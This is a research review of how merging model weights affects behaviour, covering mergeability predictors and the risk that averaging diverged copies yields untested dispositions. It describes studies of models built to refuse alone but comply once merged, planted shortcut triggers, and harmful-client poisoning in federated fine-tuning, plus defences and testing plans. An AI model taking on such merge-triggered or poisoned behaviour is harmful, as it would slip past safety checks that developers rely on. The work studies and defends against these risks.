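Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, used a weighted sum of 28 measures to predict a merged model's accuracy relative to its parents, with weights chosen to maximize the correlation between the two. They fine-tuned two sizes of an image model on each of 20 classification tasks, which gave 190 pairs for each size, and merged every pair with five methods. To test the predictor, they left out all 19 pairs involving one task, fitted the weights on the remaining pairs, and repeated this for each task.

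| Merging method | Correlation on left-out pairs, ViT-B/16 | Correlation on left-out pairs, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Weight averaging | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| TSV (reduces overlap between the task vectors' main directions) | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| TIES | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| DARE | 0.60 | 0.68 |

If the scores are normally distributed, a predictor with correlation r ranks two random pairs correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This is about 65% for a correlation of 0.45 and 75% for 0.70, compared with 50% by chance. The predictor could therefore help someone choose from many candidate pairs, but it would often rank two of them in the wrong order.

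It also gives only a ranking. When Zhou and colleagues fitted the weights to predict accuracy itself, the average correlation fell to about 0.15.

The most useful measures compared the parents' gradients, which describe how each parent's loss responds to small changes in its weights or inputs. Pairs with similar gradients merged better. Leaving out all gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 for one model size and 0.13 for the other. A smaller distance between the task vectors also predicted better merges with all five methods.

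The researchers call these shared signals necessary conditions for a good merge, but correlations of this size are too weak to support that claim. In a small experiment, they fine-tuned models with a penalty on large gradients, and the accuracy of the merges relative to their parents rose by an average of only 0.41 points.

### One model or a pairing?

Zhou and colleagues argue that mergeability depends on the partner and the merging method. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) instead treat it mainly as a property of a single fine-tuned model. For each of 824 factual questions that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong, they trained a separate adapter on text about the question's subject. The adapter corrected the answer for 639 questions. They repeatedly merged each of these 639 adapters with randomly chosen others. An adapter's mergeability score is the share of its merges that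 still answered its question correctly.

The scores varied more than they would if every adapter had the same chance of surviving. Adapters scored higher when the base model had given the right answer nearly as much probability as its top choice. The size of an adapter's changes was barely correlated with its score (rank correlation of about 0.1).

Dilution could explain this result. If merging weakens each adapter, an answer that needed only a small change to the base model is more likely to survive. The same base-model effect appeared in 81 adapters trained on whole tasks, but there the score was the merged model's accuracy, which favors tasks the base model could already do. Suppose merging preserves half of each task's gain from fine-tuning. A task that fine-tuning raised from 80% to 100% accuracy would end at 90%, while one raised from 20% to 100% would end at 60%.

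Rahamim and colleagues tested whether partners matter by merging adapters that had a perfect score with partners of high or low mergeability. The adapters' accuracy barely changed. But these adapters had already survived every random set of partners, so the researchers had selected the ones least sensitive to their partners. Adapters with scores near 0.5 would be a better test, because they survive some merges and fail in others.

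The collapse experiments support the view that the outcome depends on which models are paired. Qwen's mathematics model collapsed when Lee and colleagues merged it with the coding or finance model, but not with a medical or role-playing model. Their rescaling rule contributed to this difference, because it makes the whole update small when the other model was only lightly trained.

The data from Zhou and colleagues could settle much of the dispute for image models. One could give each of the 20 models a single mergeability value, predict each pair's result from the sum of its two values, and see how much variation remains. If much more remained than test noise could explain, that would mean the result also depends on which models are paired.

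Whether training the parents for longer helps or hurts a merge can depend on the merging method. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety on three sizes of Qwen 3.5. They saved each adapter at points from a quarter to five times its best training length, the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. The loss barrier between adapters grew steadily with training. When the adapters were merged by simple averaging, accuracy fell by 14 to 23 points by the end of training, as expected from the growing barrier. With TIES, accuracy peaked well after the best training length, at 2.5 to 8.7 points above its level at that length.

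### Average scores and gains over the best parent

One way to estimate a merged model's score is to assume that its abilities are a mix of its parents' abilities. Crisostomi does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. This reduces the amount of testing needed, but the merged model still has to answer a small set of questions.

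In the standard form of item response theory, the log-odds of a right answer rise linearly with ability. If a merged model's ability is estimated as a weighted average of its parents' abilities, its estimated chance of success on each question lies between theirs. Its estimated total score can still be higher than either parent's. Suppose one parent answers 99% of mathematics questions and 10% of Japanese questions correctly, and the other does the reverse. Averaging their log-odds gives 77% on both subjects, while each parent averages about 55%. But if both parents have a 20% chance on a question that needs both skills, the estimate is also 20%, so this method can't predict an improvement that comes from combining the skills.

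Crisostomi acknowledges that interference can break the assumption, but considers it reasonable for evolutionary search, where only merges that improve on their parents matter. The assumption is therefore unsuitable for predicting whether a merge will collapse.

*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, the finance study, found that parents with more similar weights gave a larger gain over the parents' average score (p < 0.05). Similarity had no clear relationship with the Outperform Gap, the gain over the best parent on each task (p > 0.60). The gap often dropped sharply only when the parents' weights were very far apart.

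The two results are compatible because a merge can beat the parents' average just by keeping most of the better parent's ability. For example, the merge of the finance model with the base scored 6.12 points above the parents' average but only 0.11 above the best parent per task. Similarity may therefore help predict how much ability a merge keeps, without predicting whether it can do anything new. However, the study's main results cover only fifteen merges, too few for a correlation below about 0.5 to be significant.

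Examining a merged model's internals may not help much in predicting its behavior either. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with its mathematics and coding versions. They tested the models on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic information from the last layer. The best merges mostly scored between their parents on the benchmarks, but many merges encoded more information about word forms and sentence structure than either parent, especially those with the mathematics model.

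Even the linguistic measures most closely related to benchmark scores correlated with them at only 0.14 to 0.33. This is partly because the tests are so different. For example, information about word endings is of little use for a physics question. The result also comes from one model family and one layer. A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so a merge that contains extra information does not necessarily have a new ability.

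Choudhary and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they merged a model that rates harm with one that refuses jailbreaks. They identified which attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) each model needed for its task. In each merge, about half or more of the heads that the rating parent needed were still necessary, even though the merges had almost lost the ability to rate harm.

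### Dispositions

Lee and colleagues warn that their score does not measure safety behavior and that merged models need separate safety tests. A low score could be misleading about safety because adapters that make a model broadly misaligned are small changes, so a merge of two such adapters would probably pass the test for collapse easily.

The simplest way to predict how often a merged model will show a disposition is to take the weighted average of its parents' rates. This would have worked well for refusal in one experiment by Ma and colleagues, but badly for emergent misalignment. When a misaligned model is merged with a benign one, emergent misalignment fades much faster than the misaligned parent's share of the mix.

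Results from Kozodoi and colleagues show that a forecast would need to account for many other factors. The table gives the share of harmful requests that their merged models refused, grouped by how long the parent models had trained relative to their best training length.

| Model and merging method | 1× | 3× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, simple averaging | 12.5% | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| 2B, TIES | 36.0% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
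| 2B, DARE-TIES | 37.5% | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| 4B, simple averaging | 25.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 4B, TIES | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| 4B, DARE-TIES | 53.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% |

Merging the same 4B adapters, trained for five times the best training length, produced a model that refused either 6% or 64% of harmful requests, depending on the merging method. A rule based only on the parents' behavior, or only on the loss barrier between them, could not have predicted both refusal rates. Under TIES, longer training raised the refusal rate in the 4B model but lowered it in the 2B model.

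Another possible rule is that the parent with the longer task vector determines the merged model's disposition. Choudhary and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing refusal dominate their merges. In TIES, the refusing parent won 73.5% of the sign conflicts. When they retrained that parent on less data to reduce its weight changes, the DARE-TIES merge refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, down from 85.3%, which fits the rule. But the TIES merge still refused 69.2%. The retrained parent also refused less on its own, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

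To test such a rule properly, researchers would have to fix it in advance, apply it to many pairs of parents, and check whether it predicts better than the weighted average of the parents' rates. They would also need cases where the merged model's rate falls outside the parents' range, because a weighted average can never predict those. Researchers don't yet have anything to forecast for dispositions that nobody has thought to measure. The closest substitute might be to predict which prompts will make a merged model's answers differ most from those of all its parents, and then read those answers.

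## Whether merging diverged copies could introduce untested dispositions

If nobody can forecast a merged model's dispositions, safety tests of its parents may not hold for the merge. This is a particular worry for re-synchronization, because copies of one system are so alike that testing the copies may seem to be enough. The worry rests on four premises:

1. A developer trains several copies of one AI system separately, so their weights drift apart.
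2. The developer averages the copies back into one set of weights.
3. The safety checks covered the copies but not the average.
4. A merged network can behave as none of its parents did.

If all four premises are true, the merged system may have dispositions that nobody has tested. The argument is valid, but it shows only that this is possible. The main dispute is about how likely it is.

### How well the premises hold

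Merging copies of a model could introduce untested dispositions only if the copies' weights have diverged. Copies with fixed weights stay identical however different their conversations are, so averaging them has no effect. Copies can diverge when their weights keep changing, as in federated averaging. Song and Zheng also describe a way of building large models in which separate branches diverge considerably between merges.

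Instead of averaging the copies, a developer could pool their new data and train one model on all of it, unless the data has to stay on people's phones.

The premise about testing is the most doubtful. Developers who merge models usually benchmark the result, as Cohere's team did with Command A. But benchmarks aren't a safety check, and a system that re-synchronizes every hour leaves little time for full safety tests. A developer may therefore be tempted to rely on tests of the copies. Zhou and Rodolà warn that an audit of one component applies to the merged model only if the other components already share the audited behavior. Copies of one system probably share what they learned before they split, but not what each has learned since.

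The two-weight network proves that a merged model can behave as none of its parents did. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same for language models, using models deliberately built to mostly refuse harmful requests when tested individually and mostly comply once merged. Because the effect was deliberate, it is little evidence about what merging does by accident. In the same paper, merges of ordinary, unaltered models gave harmful answers about as often as their parents did.

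### Four routes to an untested disposition

Tests may miss a tendency that all the copies share. Averaging the copies then preserves it, just as averaging two adapters mostly preserved the misalignment they shared. *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) found the same with deliberately planted shortcuts. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model to judge movie reviews and inserted special tokens that gave the answer away, for example by which token came last. When two models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, their average kept the shared shortcut, slightly weakened, and mostly lost the others.

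Merging doesn't create a tendency that all the copies already share, and deploying any one of them would carry the same risk. But ten clean test results can be mistaken for ten independent pieces of evidence. Suppose all ten copies misbehave on the same 0.1% of prompts. A test with 300 random prompts misses the misbehavior 74% of the time, and giving the same 300 prompts to every copy doesn't help. Giving each copy a different 300 lowers the chance of missing it to 5%.

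A tendency may also exist in only one copy. Averaging usually weakens it, and good tests of that copy could have found it. Zaman and colleagues averaged six models, each with a different shortcut. The merged model lost nearly all of the shortcuts and judged reviews slightly better than the individual models did. But a copy's influence depends on how far its weights have moved, which may be why refusal dominated the merges by Choudhary and colleagues. If one of ten copies has moved five times as far as each of the others, and all ten have moved in unrelated directions, that copy supplies 25/(25 + 9), or about 74%, of the squared length of the averaged update.

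Of the four dispositions, only the one that needs two copies' changes together would escape every possible test of the copies. There is a hint that merged models reorganize themselves internally. In the models that Choudhary and colleagues merged, 11 of the 104 attention heads were unnecessary for either parent's task, yet each merged model needed between four and eight of those 11. The search for needed heads finds one workable set among many, so some of the difference may be chance. As far as anyone tested, the merged models did nothing new with these heads.

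Finally, the average may lose a safeguard that the copies had. For example, testing only refusals would have missed that the same merges had nearly lost the ability to rate harm. The merges of Hu and colleagues suggest that a change in one copy out of ten might be enough to cause such a loss. If nine copies were the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B and the tenth had fully reverted to the pre-trained base, their average would be exactly the merge with an instruction-tuned share of 0.9. That merge still followed instructions well but had lost most of the tuned model's measured safety advantage over the base. Full reversion is an extreme case, though, and it is unclear how well the safety measure reflects harmful output.

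A safety fix can be lost in the same way. If a developer corrects a fault in one of ten copies after an incident and then averages all ten, the merged model gets a tenth of the correction.

### Ten copies

A small calculation illustrates how strong a joint effect might be. Suppose ten copies start from a version of the two-weight network, which outputs w₂ · w₁ · x, with both weights at 0. Training raises w₁ to 1 in copy A and w₂ to 1 in copy B, and the other eight copies stay unchanged. All ten output 0, so testing each copy finds no response to x.

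Plain averaging scales each copy's change to 1/10 of its original size. The merged weights are (0.1, 0.1) and the output is 0.1 · 0.1 · x = 0.01x, so the joint effect is 1/100 of its full size. If the developer adds the updates instead, the merged weights are (1, 1) and the joint effect appears in full.

| What the copies changed | Strength in the plain average | Strength in the sum of updates |
|---|---|---|
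| One copy changed something that works alone | 1/10 | 1 |
| Two copies made changes that work only together | 1/100 | 1 |
| All ten copies made the same change, which works alone | 1 | 10 |
| All ten copies made the same two changes, which work only together | 1 | 100 |

Developers may prefer to add the copies' updates rather than average them, because if ten copies learned different things, averaging keeps only a tenth of each update. Adding keeps each update in full but exaggerates whatever the copies learned in common. If every copy's update is multiplied by a merge coefficient c, a change that works alone has weight c, and an effect that needs changes from two copies has weight c². A compromise of c = 0.3 gives weights of 0.3 and 0.09, respectively.

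These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for real systems, where a joint effect could involve millions of weights in many layers. Whether a hundredth of the effect is negligible also depends on the behavior it changes. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 times, and a joint effect at full strength would raise the log-odds of that answer by 20. Averaging the updates would raise the log-odds by only 0.2, which increases the rate from 0.100% to 0.122%, or about 220 extra harmful answers per million. Adding the updates would raise the log-odds by the full 20 and make the harmful answer almost certain.

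Repeated re-synchronization undoes the dilution. If each average becomes the next starting version and copies A and B make the same changes again, the merged weights are (0.2, 0.2) after two rounds and (1, 1) after ten. The joint effect grows as the square of the number of rounds, from 0.01 after one round to 0.04 after two and 1 after ten. But from round two, the effect also appears in the copies. Copy A starts that round at (0.1, 0.1) and ends at (1.1, 0.1), so it outputs 0.11x, nearly three times as much as the new average. Tests of the copies would then have a good chance of catching the problem if the developer repeats them every round and includes an input like x.

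### Does small drift keep behavior close to an average?

A common reply to the argument is that copies that have barely drifted will merge into something close to their average behavior. In the two-weight network this is right. For any number of copies, the output of the averaged network minus the average of the copies' outputs is

−(mean of w₁w₂ − mean of w₁ · mean of w₂) · x.

The expression in brackets is the covariance of the two weights across the copies. In the ten-copy case it is 0 − 0.01, which gives the output of 0.01x. As with two parents, halving the drift divides the covariance by four. In a large network with small drift, the leading term of the difference is also a sum of covariances, each multiplied by a second derivative of the output. Interference between copies grows as they train apart, so re-synchronizing them frequently makes each merge safer in this respect.

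Averaging also keeps the merged model near the version that the copies started from. If ten updates have the same length and point in unrelated directions, their average is 1/√10, or about 0.32, times as long as a single update. The merged model's distance from each copy is √0.9, or about 0.95, times the length of a single update. The merged model is therefore three times as far from each copy as from the starting version, so tests of the starting version may be better evidence about the merged model than tests of the copies. Adding the ten updates instead of averaging them would move the model about 3.2 times as far as a single update does.

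However, a small change in the weights can greatly change behavior. For example, small adapters can cause broad misalignment. Lee and colleagues found that most of the merges they compared were harmless, which is somewhat reassuring, but they measured abilities, not dispositions. Small drift makes unexpected behavior less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Evidence from federated language models

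There seems to be no direct evidence from language models on whether periodic averaging creates new dispositions. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the dispositions of each copy and of their average, in federated learning or other training with periodic averaging. The closest experiments train some or all of the copies on harmful data and then test the combined model.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian et al., 2026) simulated ten clients that jointly fine-tuned adapters for Llama-3.1-8B. Each client had 500 examples, which were ordinary chat data for some clients and harmful data for the others. In each of 100 rounds, three randomly chosen clients trained for ten steps and the server averaged their updates. A judge model then rated the final model's answers to harmful requests. The table shows how many it rated as safe for each of two sources of ordinary data.

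| Clients with harmful data | Safe answers, LMSYS-Chat | Safe answers, WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 75.8% | 53.9% |
| 2 of 10 | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 14.8% | 7.9% |
| 4 of 10 | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 7.7% | 5.0% |

Two harmful clients out of ten were enough to remove most of the safe answers, which seriously undermines the reply that averaging weakens what only a few copies have. One reason is that each client taking part in a round has a weight of 1/3, not 1/10, and at least one harmful client takes part in 53% of rounds. Accumulation is probably more important, because each harmful client takes part about 30 times and starts each time from a model that already contains the effects of its earlier updates. The result should therefore resemble training on a mixture with 20% harmful data more than a single merge in which harmful copies have 20% of the weight. The ordinary chat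 data may also have done little to restore safe answers, since safety was already far from perfect without harmful clients.

Averaging methods designed to resist outliers hardly helped. With three harmful clients and LMSYS-Chat data, the best of seven such methods raised safe answers from 14.8% to 20.6%. Tao and colleagues did much better by using a simple classifier to detect suspicious updates from each client's first-layer weight changes and then reducing the influence of those updates. Three versions of this defense raised safe answers to between 66.0% and 77.1%. But they trained the classifier on labeled updates from the same kinds of harmful and ordinary data. It can therefore recognize a known problem in one copy, but not a tendency that nobody has thought of or a joint effect of two harmless-looking updates.

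In *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, Noh and Baek (2025) gave each of 20 clients 1,000 examples for training its copy of the model, 30% of them with unacceptable responses. After 50 rounds of federated averaging, the model answered 72.5% of harmful requests harmlessly, down from 99.6%. Its usefulness score also fell, from 6.8 to 2.7 out of 10, so the training had damaged more than its safety.

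Noh and Baek's results also illustrate how a check can miss a fault that all the copies share. Llama Guard 3, an existing safety filter, caught only 0.5% of the unacceptable responses in the training data. After they fine-tuned it on similar examples, it caught 73.7%. Harmful training data can also come from users with no bad intentions. *FedDetox* (2026) gives the example of private emails, in which emotional messages from ordinary users can act as toxic training examples and weaken a shared model's safeguards.

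The changes in these experiments appear to be inherited from the harmful data. Because the researchers report results only for the combined models, nobody can tell whether any of these models did something that all the copies avoided. Finding out would not take long, since a basic run by Tao and colleagues took 2 hours and 35 minutes. Researchers could save the three trained copies from every round, give the copies and their average the same wide range of prompts, and look for behaviors that the average shows more often or less often than every one of the copies. They should start with harmless data, because a new disposition would be surprising there.

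### What a check after merging would have to cover

The best reply to the whole argument is that the developer can test the merged model, after which it is no longer true that nobody checked it. Song and Zheng object that merged models may show unsafe behaviors that their parents lacked and that no one can test every possible input. The second point is true of every model, including one that a developer has only trained a little longer, but merging changes how far old test results still apply.

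The check has to use the exact weights that will be deployed, because some behaviors switch within a narrow range of merge coefficients. It also has to measure several kinds of behavior separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark with eight kinds of misaligned behavior, because two models with the same overall misalignment rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways. The benchmark also compares harmful fine-tuning with matched benign fine-tuning and is designed to separate misalignment from a loss of ability. A similar control for re-synchronization would average copies trained on comparable but harmless data to show how much of a change comes from averaging itself.

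Each safeguard needs its own test, because a merged model can do well on one and fail another. A model that is supposed to recognize degrees of harm, refuse dangerous requests and help with harmless ones therefore needs three tests. The developer should also test the merged model in every field in which a copy was trained, since narrow harmful behavior can remain after its broader warning signs have faded.

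To look for joint effects, testers need prompts that combine what different copies learned. If one copy trained on medical conversations and another on sales, they could ask the merged model to advise a patient on an expensive treatment. Ten copies make 45 pairs, which is manageable. Song and Zheng cite work in which the reported gains from merging shrank or disappeared when tests required several abilities at once, so testing each ability separately can make a merge look better than it is. Testers should also run the copies on the same prompts and read the answers where the merged model differs from all of them. These comparisons can't reveal a tendency that all the copies share. Finding one requires new prompts that none of the earlier tests used.

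Rare behaviors make it hard to test every merge thoroughly. To be 95% confident that a behavior occurs less than once in 10,000 answers, testers need about 30,000 answers without a single case. Repeating that test after each of 100 rounds of re-synchronization would take three million answers, roughly three times as many as the search for the Japanese mathematics merge required. A large developer could do this, but probably not every hour and for every behavior. A short test after each merge and a full one at longer intervals might be a reasonable compromise.

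The short test should compare the model with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous round. If the developer accepts a drop of half a percentage point in the refusal rate each round, a hundred rounds can add up to a 50-point drop.

If a check finds a problem, the developer can repair the merged model directly. In every round, Noh and Baek gave the merged model brief safety training on its own corrected answers. This raised the share of harmless answers from 72.5% to 96.2% and restored most of the model's usefulness. But the repair also changes the weights, so the final test has to come after it, and the previous version should stay in service until the new one passes.
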